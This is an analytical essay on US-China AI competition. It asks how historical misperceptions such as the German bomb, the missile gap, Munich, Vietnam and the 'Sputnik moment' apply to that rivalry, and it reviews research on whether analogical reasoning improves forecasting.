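# Historical misjudgements between great powers as analogies for AI competition

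## The AI rivalry and the ways states misjudge each other

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence, and American officials and company leaders commonly describe their rivalry as a race. Arguments about how to run that race, or whether to run it at all, often draw on history. Writers who want restraint cite the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans feared a Soviet missile lead that did not exist, while those who want speed cite rivals who turned out to be further ahead, or more hostile, than most officials had believed. In each case a state misjudged its opponent's strength, aims or resolve, an error that scholars of international relations call misperception. Whether these cases apply to AI depends on what the present rivalry consists of and what kind of mistake each state made.

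### The rivalry in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead on the American side. Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that dozens of Chinese firms build competitive models, and that they come from unlikely places. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained without any Nvidia hardware. The leading American labs mostly keep their models private and sell access to them, while many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The number of developers makes it hard for outsiders to predict where the next strong Chinese model will come from, and Gul notes that even experienced China watchers are often caught off guard.

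Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend on who measures and how. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, ran the model DeepSeek V4 Pro through nine sets of test questions. It used a statistical method from school examinations that gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score, and calculates the chance of a right answer from the difference between them. DeepSeek V4 scored level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own report, using tests the company had chosen, placed the model level with American ones about two months old.

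Both figures can be correct. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and has not published, it scored 44% against 78%. Percentages need some care, because a test leaves little room for a gap to show when the best models score close to full marks. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, leads with Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of a gap of around 3 percent, down from its estimate of 15 percent earlier in the year. It also quotes a Tsinghua University dean who estimates the lag at two to three months, and a former head of a Chinese research academy who sees weaknesses in harder reasoning and tool use. Epoch AI, a research organisation with its own index of capabilities, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023,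 with a range of four to 14.

A single release can upset these estimates. In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding, which builds the visible part of websites, in tests by the evaluator Arena. Axios covered the result in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). One branch of programming is narrow evidence for so broad a claim, and in Arena's broader text ranking, the Anthropic model that Axios said Kimi beat was the company's previous flagship.

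Measuring China's lag in months also conflates two sources of its strength. The pseudonymous tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what it derives from the United States. The derived part includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The gap that matters to them is the one that would remain if American companies slowed down, which model rankings do not measure.

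Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a large and growing Chinese deficit in computing power as a result. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Chinese labs, especially start-ups, are also short of capital. China is now restricting chip imports too. President Trump approved the export of Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the newest, but *Where Are They Now* quotes the US Commerce Secretary confirming in April 2026 that Nvidia had sold none to China because the Chinese government "has not let them buy the chips". Egypt Independent reported in mid-2026 that Beijing had still not cleared the H200 for import.

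The official American aim is "global AI dominance". The phrase comes from Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, which the Department of War (2026) quotes at the start of its AI strategy. The president used it again in June 2026 in the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The administration writes on its *AI Action Plan* website that the country is in a race to achieve such dominance and will win it. The two governments have meanwhile begun to talk about AI, including at a meeting of their presidents in September 2026.

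### What the word "race" covers

At least three contests go by the name of the AI race, and a country can lead in one while it trails in another.

Armed forces compete to put AI to use in combat, intelligence and planning. The Department of War's strategy requires that the newest commercial models reach American forces within 30 days of public release. It also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what its makers intend. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race. Under the definition it adopts, an arms race requires military spending to grow abnormally fast, at 10 percent a year or more. It cites an estimate of about $5 billion for AI research in the American defence budget for 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of the total. Those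 budget figures are now out of date, but the paper also warns that the mere belief in a race can lead armed forces to skip tests, a danger that does not depend on how much they spend. Its example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose developers, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

Companies compete for customers, and countries compete for the gains from using AI throughout their economies. Chinese developers are doing well in this contest. China Daily reported in October 2026 that a DeepSeek model was the most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among models. The contest has many prizes and no obvious end. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the two countries, including one to build AI into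 the economy while managing the disruption and one to shape the technology that the rest of the world adopts.

The third contest, for superintelligence, gives the AI rivalry its urgency. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would far exceed that. If AGI could speed up the design of its own successors, superintelligence might soon follow, and some writers expect the first country to reach it to gain lasting dominance. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. This would be a sprint, meaning a crash national effort to reach a technology before a rival does. *Against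 racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both linked a more democratic world to democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states.

Analysts disagree about whether China has entered this contest. Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race to AGI is among companies, most of them American. Analysts also disagree about whether the contest has an end. The Moon landing settled the space race, but an article in Lawfare argues that AI has no such moment. This argument is hard to answer for military and commercial competition, where a lead must be maintained year after year. It is less persuasive to those who expect superintelligence, because they think it would end the contest by giving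 the winner a decisive and permanent advantage.

Evidence about one contest often ends up in arguments about another. A Chinese model that programmers like and can afford is good evidence of commercial strength, but it is weak evidence about the People's Liberation Army and even weaker evidence about whether anyone in Beijing has decided on a sprint.

### Capability, intention and resolve

A state can misjudge what a rival can do, what the rival wants, or how much the rival will sacrifice to get it.

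The missile gap was an error about capability. Around 1960, many Americans believed the Soviet Union had a large and growing force of long-range missiles, when it had only a handful. States can also underestimate capability, as when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, years before most American estimates. In the war scare of 1983, some Soviet officials misjudged intention, fearing that a NATO exercise was cover for a nuclear attack. In Vietnam, the Americans misjudged resolve. They counted on bombing to make the North give up, but it fought on for another decade.

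States can misjudge each other's capability, intentions and resolve in AI too. The spread between two months and eight shows how uncertain capability is even for models that anyone can download and test, and unreleased models are harder still to assess. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is stronger, and both may enter a confrontation expecting to win. China's attitude to superintelligence is a question of intention. The H200, an American chip, bears on resolve. It was on offer when Chinese developers were short of computing power, yet Beijing held it back. Anyone who inferred from the shortage that China would accept the chip would have been wrong.

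These errors matter because leaders act on what they believe. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller argues that a state might launch a preventive attack if it feared that AGI would let a rival carry out a disarming first strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in the period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of their rivals' capabilities and intentions, and suggests that a faster and more open race might shorten that period. Miles Brundage, by contrast, argues that speed is dangerous because competitors under pressure cut corners on safety. Which of them is right depends partly on whether racing states would let each other see anything of their work.

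### The security dilemma and two accounts of hostility

A state can threaten its neighbours even if it wants only to be safe. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, and both may end up worse off. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard definition in 1978. Scharre, who applies the idea to military AI, adds Charles Glaser's qualification that making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, and may deter that rival. The harm comes from how the rival responds. Germany worked on poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on it. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained much. Scharre sees a similar danger in the speed of automated warfare. If one country hands more decisions to machines because they react faster, its opponents feel pressure to follow, and all of them may end up with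 less control over a war.

To decide what to do about a particular opponent, people need more than the dilemma, so they turn to one of two accounts of how conflict comes about. Jervis contrasted these accounts in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

In the spiral model, hostility grows because each side reads the other's defensive acts as aggressive. State A arms because it fears state B. B knows that it means no harm, so it cannot see why A would need the weapons except to attack, and it arms in turn. A takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Neither side wanted the quarrel, and the remedy is reassurance through restraint, openness about one's forces, and acts that an aggressor would have too much to lose by imitating.

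In the deterrence model, conflict starts when an aggressor doubts its opponent's strength or will. The aggressor makes a small demand to test its opponent, and if the opponent gives way in the hope of calming it, the aggressor concludes that a larger demand will succeed too. The model's remedy is for the opponent to show its strength and its readiness to use it.

The spiral and deterrence models lead to opposite policies towards the same rival. Suppose that China, cut off from the best American chips, spends heavily on making its own. A reader of the spiral model sees a country reacting to a threat and expects tighter controls to deepen its fear and speed up its efforts. This reader would loosen the controls, or at least offer some assurance about their purpose. A reader of the deterrence model sees a determined competitor and expects looser controls to give it the means to win and teach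 it that pressure works. Either policy does harm if the diagnosis is wrong, because firmness confirms the fears of a frightened state and reassurance encourages an ambitious one to go further.

The rival's behaviour may not reveal which diagnosis is right, because frightened and ambitious states both arm. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, found this kind of ambiguity in the reaction to DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025. DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia H800s, chips with reduced specifications for sale in China under the export rules. Each side could reconcile R1's success with what it already believed. Official American texts presented it as evidence that the controls leaked and that more were needed, while Chinese state media presented it as proof that the blockade had failed and that sanctions only push Chinese firms to innovate on their own.

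Because the present evidence can be read in such different ways, writers rely heavily on historical episodes, and the choice of episode usually implies a diagnosis of the rival. A writer who begins with the outbreak of war in 1914, the usual example of a spiral, has already half assumed that the rival is afraid, while one who begins with the appeasement of Hitler in 1938 has half assumed that it is not. Episodes in which a state misjudged a rival's capability also influence the argument. The case for a sprint looks foolish in hindsight if the threat was exaggerated, and prudent if it was underrated.

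A single episode can support both sides of the argument. Within days of R1's release, Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, and a wake-up call for a country at risk of losing its lead. Sputnik spurred American science, but it also fed the fear of a missile gap.

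## What a historical analogy claims, and whether analogies improve judgement

The phrase "Sputnik moment" implies an argument. In 1957 a rival surprised the United States with a technical feat, the country seemed to be falling behind, and a national effort put it back in front. In 2025 a rival surprised it again, so the danger must be the same and the same remedy should work. Most historical analogies in the AI debate also leave their premises unstated, and nobody can test them without first writing those premises out.

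### The form of the argument

An analogical argument compares a source case, the past episode someone argues from, with a target case, the present situation. The source had features A and B, and the target has A, so the target probably has B too, or soon will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that the conclusion never follows with certainty and that the support for it ranges from very strong to almost nothing.

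One of the encyclopedia's examples of a weak analogy dates from 1785. The philosopher Thomas Reid observed that, like the Earth, other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that living creatures inhabit them. The similarities were real, but having a moon does little to explain why the Earth has life, and Reid's list left out air and liquid water, which do much to explain it.

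The philosopher of science Mary Hesse supplied terms for what went wrong. Horizontal relations are the similarities between two cases, and vertical relations are the links within a single case, especially causal ones. An analogy can have many horizontal relations and still fail for lack of a vertical one. Finding A in the target case is some reason to expect B only if A helped to cause B in the source case.

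Even a genuine cause may not have been enough on its own to produce B. At Munich in 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, accepted Hitler's claim to the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia, and within a year Europe was at war. The concession encouraged Hitler because he wanted far more than the Sudetenland. The same concession to a state with limited aims might have ended the dispute. So a writer who cites Munich against relaxing the chip controls on China needs separate evidence that China's aims are unlimited. The usual lesson also assumes that firmness in 1938 would have stopped Hitler. Nobody has proved this, as the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong points out in *Beware of Munich* (2021).

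The economist John Maynard Keynes sorted the features of the two cases in an analogy into three groups. The positive analogy consists of known similarities, and the negative analogy of known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features known to be true of the past case but still unknown in the present one, and every prediction comes from this group. The group is very large for AI. For example, we know how the missile race of the 1950s ended, but not whether the AI race has an end.

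Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. No such equations govern the events of 1957 and 2025, so historical analogies belong much nearer to Reid's end of the range, where a good argument gives people a reason to take an idea seriously and investigate it.

### Listing likenesses and differences

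Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, recommended in *Thinking in Time* (1986) that officials first separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume. When a past case comes to mind, officials should write down how it resembles the present and how it differs before they discuss what to do.

The exercise is meant to slow people down. May had found in earlier work that policymakers tend to seize on the first comparison that occurs to them without testing whether it fits. Robert Jervis added that people remember how an episode turned out without studying why, so their lessons are superficial and too general. The likenesses are what bring a case to mind, so it takes more work to find the differences.

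American Affairs' *Analogy and Strategy* applies the method to the United States and China, using an unusual source, the competition between Britain and the rising United States from 1901 to 1910. Britain led the world in manufacturing in 1880, but by 1913 it had dropped to third and the United States was far ahead. America was slower to turn its wealth into military power, and in 1906 it had 15 battleships in service against Britain's 61. The essay lists as a similarity that both competitions are mainly economic. A naval planner watching Chinese shipyards might well list that as a difference, so the list reflects judgements as well as facts.

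The same decade offers a second source in Germany, which also overtook Britain in industry and had 31 battleships by 1906. Britain and America stayed at peace, while Britain and Germany went to war in 1914. Both cases had a rising industrial challenger, so the rise alone cannot explain either outcome. Anyone arguing from this period has to find how the German case differed from the American one. The essay cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who blames Germany's decision to become a global military power when its real strengths lay in its banks, factories and universities. If Luttwak is right, China's military spending is the warning sign to watch, and its growth alone is a poor one. Comparing two sources with different outcomes does more to reveal a cause than listing many similarities to one of them.

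### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu in 1965

The most closely studied case of a government using analogies is the American decision to fight a ground war in Vietnam. By the end of June 1965, American aircraft had been bombing the North for more than four months. President Lyndon Johnson was close to raising the number of American troops in the South from 70,000 to over 200,000, according to the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war (reproduced on the website Famous Trials). His advisers drew analogies with three earlier episodes.

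In late June, George Ball, the under secretary of state, sent his colleagues a memorandum warning against the course they were on. France had fought for years to keep Indochina and gave up after Vietnamese forces captured its garrison at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Ball argued from this defeat that a second Western army would do no better.

While deliberating, Johnson scribbled a note, which Khong quotes: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, made the same comparison in the July meetings. On this view, the stakes went far beyond South Vietnam, and a retreat would bring on a worse war later.

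Korea was the third source. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had handled East Asian affairs at the State Department when the Korean War began. In 1950 the communist North had invaded the South, American troops had intervened, and South Korea had survived. If Vietnam was another Korea, the enemy was an outside aggressor and American soldiers could stop it. Korea was also a warning, because China had entered the war when American forces came near its border. In 1965 officials were careful not to let the bombing and troop build-up look like preparations to invade North Vietnam.

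The analogies to Korea and Munich prevailed. Johnson approved the larger war in July, but in a form that owed more to the Korea analogy, with gradual bombing and no invasion of North Vietnam.

*Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) argues that leaders use analogies to think through decisions, not merely to sell them. An analogy helps them define the challenge their country faces, judge how much is at stake and find a course of action. It also helps them assess whether that action is right and how likely it is to succeed. The Munich analogy gave strong guidance on the stakes and the morality of resisting. The Korean analogy covered both and also gave leaders a reason to expect success.

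Johnson's note is good evidence for Khong's view because he wrote it for himself, not to persuade others. The limited form of the war also fits that view, since Munich alone would have justified much greater force. But China bordered North Vietnam and had tested an atomic bomb the year before, so a cautious president could have feared Chinese intervention without thinking of Korea. Some officials may also have found Munich the more convincing comparison because they already wanted to fight.

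The administration had heard how Vietnam differed from the earlier cases. In 1964 Ball had set out the differences from South Korea, which had a steadier government, a United Nations mandate for its defence and an enemy that invaded openly across a border. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend of Johnson's, told him repeatedly that Vietnam was not another Munich, but neither he nor Ball changed the decision.

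McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965) to show that the American position differed from the French one. The paper described a France that had spent seven years trying to restore colonial rule against "a communist-led revolution for national independence". According to American Affairs, Neustadt and May thought Bundy had picked the wrong year, because France in 1954 was at the end of its war, while the United States in 1965 stood about where France had been in 1950 and 1951, before its heavy commitment and losses. Bundy's differences could all be accurate and still not address the question that mattered, which was how a country gets from France's position in 1950 to its position in 1954.

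Khong reports that specialists have generally found that historical analogies lead policymakers astray. That finding deserves somewhat less weight because scholars study disasters more than quiet successes. Historians have little to explain when an analogy helped an official avoid a war. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide in advance which cases to count.

### What the experiments measured

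The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether irrelevant similarities to past events can change people's advice. In the third experiment in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), 42 political science students read about an invented crisis in which a large country threatened a small one, then recommended what the United States should do. The crisis was the same for all the students, but the incidental details differed. In the version that recalled the Second World War, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In the version that recalled Vietnam, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall. Students who read the Second World War version favoured stronger intervention than those who read the Vietnam version.

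The sample of 42 students was small, and none of them had ever run a foreign policy. Gilovich's other two experiments partly address that objection because they used professionals. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. They gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. So expertise does not reliably protect people from being swayed by irrelevant similarities.

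Analogies also persuade the public. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) ran three experiments in which 4,444 Americans read about a president justifying a foreign policy. Belief that the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher when he used a historical analogy than when he did not. Analogies worked better than appeals to gut feeling and about as well as other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice. The experiments measured persuasion, and bad analogies can persuade people too.

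The best evidence on accuracy is more encouraging. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked experts to predict the decisions made in eight real conflicts, most of them disguised. The conflicts included a nurses' pay claim, a hostile takeover and a sit-in by artists at a gallery. In the only one between states, a country threatened to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam. Each conflict came with three to six possible outcomes.

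Some experts simply chose the outcome they thought likeliest. Others followed a procedure:

1. They listed as many similar past cases as they could.
2. They wrote down how each case resembled the present conflict and how it differed, and scored the similarity from 0 to 10.
3. They matched the result of each past case to one of the possible outcomes.

The researchers then took the outcome of the highest-scoring case as the forecast. The expert supplied the history but did not make the prediction.

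| Source of the forecast | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts without a method | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Experts with one analogy | 38% |
| Experts with two or more analogies | 56% |
| Two or more analogies, and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The procedure did better in seven of the eight conflicts. In the dispute over the dam, 92 percent of its forecasts were right, against 50 percent for experts without a method, though these figures come from only 12 and eight forecasts. Experts with five or more years in conflict management produced slightly less accurate analogies than those with less experience. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that in a companion study of unaided experts, high-confidence forecasts were right 28 percent of the time and low-confidence ones 41 percent.

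The rule for picking the forecast also mattered. In 22 cases, experts made a prediction that contradicted their own analogies, and a quarter of those predictions were correct. Applying the rule to the same experts' analogies gave the correct prediction 45 percent of the time. People seem better at remembering relevant history than at using it to make predictions.

These results call for caution because Green and Armstrong studied only eight conflicts and did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They also counted as "unaided" the 44 forecasts from people who had tried the procedure and could think of no analogy. This does not seem to have biased the comparison. People who cannot recall similar cases might know less, but this group was right 34 percent of the time, slightly more often than the other unaided forecasters. The 60 percent figure comes from 23 forecasts. More than half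 of the forecasts made with the procedure were still wrong.

Political argument about AI rarely follows this procedure. A senator or an essayist usually offers one analogy, chosen because it supports the conclusion. The closest match in the study is the group of experts who offered a single analogy. They were right 38 percent of the time, not far above chance.

Neither body of work settles how far history can guide anyone on a technology without precedent. Gilovich's crisis was imaginary, so there was no correct recommendation, and he showed only that irrelevant details sway people. Relevant history might still help them. Green and Armstrong studied recurring kinds of dispute with a short list of possible endings. They say their method is useful only where experts can think of analogies, and it worked best where the experts had lived through the earlier case. Nobody has lived through a race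 to superintelligence or could write a reliable list of the ways it might end.

Some questions about AI are closer to the dispute over the dam, such as whether Beijing will retaliate against a new export control or would sign an agreement on testing. Both are decisions that governments make under pressure, and history has many examples of such decisions. We cannot learn from past disputes whether superintelligence would give its first owner a lasting advantage, because that is a question about the technology.

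Analogies have uses other than prediction. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* separates predictive analogies from conceptual ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age and finds that many do not depend on the two technologies being alike. These works borrow concepts, take warnings from failures, or use the radical proposals of the 1940s to open discussion of ambitious ones today. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have placed dangerous nuclear work under an international body. One of the reviewed works concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and predicts that rivals will consider any AI agreement unfair if it locks in one country's lead. The large differences between bombs and software matter little here, because Soviet suspicion, rather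 than the technology, caused the failure.

### R1 as a "Sputnik moment"

The claim about DeepSeek's R1 is a useful one to examine because nearly two years of evidence have accumulated since January 2025. Neustadt and May's method begins with the list.

| | Sputnik, October 1957 | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Likenesses** | | |
| Origin | The main rival of the United States | The main rival of the United States |
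| Expectation | Most Americans assumed a safe technical lead | Many Americans assumed a safe technical lead |
| Reaction | Public alarm and calls for a national effort | Public alarm and calls for a national effort |
| **Differences** | | |
| Priority | First satellite, before any American one | About four months after the preview of OpenAI's comparable model, o1 |
| Builder | A state rocket programme | A private company |
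| American inputs | None of importance | Nvidia chips and Nvidia's CUDA software |
| Military meaning | The same rocket could carry a warhead to America | No comparably direct link |
| Access | Secret rocket | A model that anyone could download |

Two of the three likenesses concern what Americans felt and expected, while the differences mostly concern the things being compared. That is a reason to be suspicious of the analogy, since people can be alarmed by mistake. Investors were certainly alarmed. Liu and Widder note that Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in value on 27 January 2025 on fears that efficient models would need fewer chips. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, meanwhile celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead.

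The phrase "Sputnik moment" implies several conclusions, some better supported than others. The most modest is that the rival was more capable than Americans had believed. R1 is direct evidence of this, because it performed competitively with a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed such a model required. The comparison with Sputnik adds no further evidence.

R1 gave less support than the 1957 satellite did to the bolder conclusion that the United States was about to lose its lead. The rocket that launched the satellite showed that the Soviet Union could send a warhead across the world, and the Americans had yet to put up a satellite of their own. R1 matched a level that an American company had already reached, and it did so on American chips. Engineers on the Chinese website Zhihu who cheered the model also remarked on its dependence on Nvidia's software. Since then, Chinese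 models have stayed close to the American frontier but have not generally overtaken it.

The remedy is the weakest part of the Sputnik analogy. After Sputnik, Congress created NASA and put federal money into science teaching, and the United States went on to land on the Moon. Calling something a Sputnik moment therefore suggests that spending will succeed again, much as the Korean analogy gave Johnson's advisers a reason to expect success. Federal money could make a large difference in 1958 because space research had little other support. By 2025 American companies were already investing vast sums in AI, and R1 was surprising because it had needed so little computing power. Liu and Widder found that American officials nonetheless used R1 to argue for "energy dominance" and a faster build-out. There may be good reasons to build more data centres, but they have to be based on what computing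 power can do now.

The comparison with Sputnik also holds in a way that the politicians who made it did not intend. Sputnik fed the missile-gap scare because it was visible while most other Soviet work was hidden. The conditions for that mistake were present again in 2025, when anyone could download R1 but outsiders could only guess how many chips DeepSeek owned or what else it was building.

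## Overestimating a rival's strength: the German bomb and the missile gap

Twice within twenty years, American experts urged their government to build a new weapon before a totalitarian rival could, and both times they overestimated the rival's progress. Nazi Germany gave up on an atomic bomb in 1942, three years before the Americans finished theirs. In 1961 the Soviet Union had four launchers for intercontinental missiles, though American forecasts had allowed for as many as 200. Writers on AI now cite both episodes as a warning against a sprint to superintelligence.

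### The German bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. When German scientists became the first to split the uranium atom, he feared that Hitler would get a bomb before anyone else. On 2 August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, urging him to support American work on a bomb. Belfield (2022) recounts what followed in *Are you really in a race?*, drawing mainly on books by the historian Richard Rhodes and the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg.

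The letter had little effect for two years. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme on 9 October 1941, after British scientists offered to share their research. In its peak year, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP.

In June 1942, Germany decided against the industrial effort that an atomic bomb required, and from then on did only small-scale research. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists advising him expected a bomb to take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war. German industry was also short of raw materials and workers. The Americans did not know about this decision when their scientists achieved the first chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942.

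Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working on the bomb at Los Alamos, resigned after a British colleague told him in the autumn of 1944 that there was no German programme to deter. By Ellsberg's account he was the only scientist to do so, and officials threatened him with deportation to stop him telling the others why. One of Belfield's readers replied that the information Rotblat acted on was available to everyone at Los Alamos. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled that many of his colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and others because they hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan.

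Some scientists later had second thoughts. In July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, 70 of them signed Szilard's petition against using the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept the petition from reaching President Truman, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

### From the bomber gap to the missile gap

The next false alarm began in 1955, when the Soviet air force flew what seem to have been the same ten new bombers past a Moscow reviewing stand in different formations, so that foreign observers counted at least 20. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, analysts could infer a total force of up to 40 from that count, and a series of overestimates followed. Kyle Balzer's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*, published in The Strategy Bridge, reports that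 in 1955 American analysts forecast nearly 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960. The Soviet Union built only 93 of the type shown in Moscow, by Belfield's count, while the American bomber fleet grew to more than 2,500.

Missiles soon replaced bombers as the main worry. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik. On 7 November the Gaither Report, by a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned of a missile gap. Analysts forecast up to 1,000 Soviet missiles by mid-1961.

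The number mattered because most American nuclear weapons were on bombers, and a missile attack could destroy bombers on the ground. The CIA later calculated that the Soviet Union could be confident of hitting the 25 largest American urban areas if it had about 50 launchers, and moderately confident of severely damaging the bomber bases in one salvo if it had about 100. A Soviet force of about 100 launchers might have been able to attack without fear of retaliation, or the Soviet Union might have used the threat of an attack to blackmail the United States.

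Some evidence soon pointed to a slower programme. A panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet pace was "deliberate". American agencies accepted this and dropped the idea of a Soviet crash programme, but their next forecast was still for 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961. According to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a formerly secret CIA history, the agencies made this mistake because they did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few of their first, unwieldy ICBMs. Analysts took continued testing as a sign that deployment would follow.

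In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the new secretary of defence, told Congress that there was no missile gap. He explained that the intelligence agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build, rather than what it could build, as they had before. Senators suspected the administration of changing the method to make the gap disappear. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the next hearing, had the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, questioned into the late afternoon.

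The agencies then searched for the missiles. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam. U-2 spy planes had photographed too little of the country to show whether there were others. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona satellite brought back more usable pictures than all 24 U-2 flights. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, reported in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few ICBMs. By September the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

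Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, made the American advantage public in a speech to business leaders on 21 October 1961, which Time excerpted at length. He said that after a Soviet surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. Years later he told WGBH that he and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, had concluded by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour. McNamara had embarrassed the White House when he first told reporters this.

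### Ellsberg's four missiles

Most retellings of the missile gap end with a strikingly low count of Soviet missiles. Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that a 1961 intelligence estimate found "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs, all at Plesetsk in the north. The American Prospect (1994) also attributes the number to a 1961 estimate, which Belfield identifies as the one dated 7 June. But the declassified text of that estimate, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), gives a very different figure from four, as does the 21 September revision, published in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961).

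| Date and source of the estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid to late 1961 |
|---|---|
| February 1960, joint forecast | 140–200 |
| June 1961, joint estimate | 50–100 |
| June 1961, Air Force | At least 120 |
| June 1961, State Department | 75–125 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "A few" |
| September 1961, joint estimate | 10–25 |
| September 1961, Air Force | About 50 |
| Later CIA analysis | 4 |

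Ellsberg was right about the Soviet force but apparently wrong about what American officials knew. His figure of four matches the CIA analysis that Parkinson and Potter cite, which was completed after years of further evidence. In September 1961 the analysts had not yet confirmed that there were any launchers at Plesetsk, though they thought there might be two, or four or more.

The error does not mean the missile gap was real. Even 25 launchers were far too few to disarm the United States, and the September estimate described them as only a limited threat to American nuclear forces. But officials learned this more gradually than the story of four missiles implies. In June the Air Force believed there were 120 launchers, while the Army, using the same evidence, believed there were almost none.

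### Why the error lasted

Soviet secrecy left much to guesswork. The authorities withheld the names of test ranges that Western newspapers printed freely, moved missile equipment at night and gave missile troops false postal addresses. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the Americans had to prove a negative. One photograph of a launcher would have confirmed a deployment, but ruling one out required pictures of every likely site. Eisenhower also stopped the U-2 flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests.

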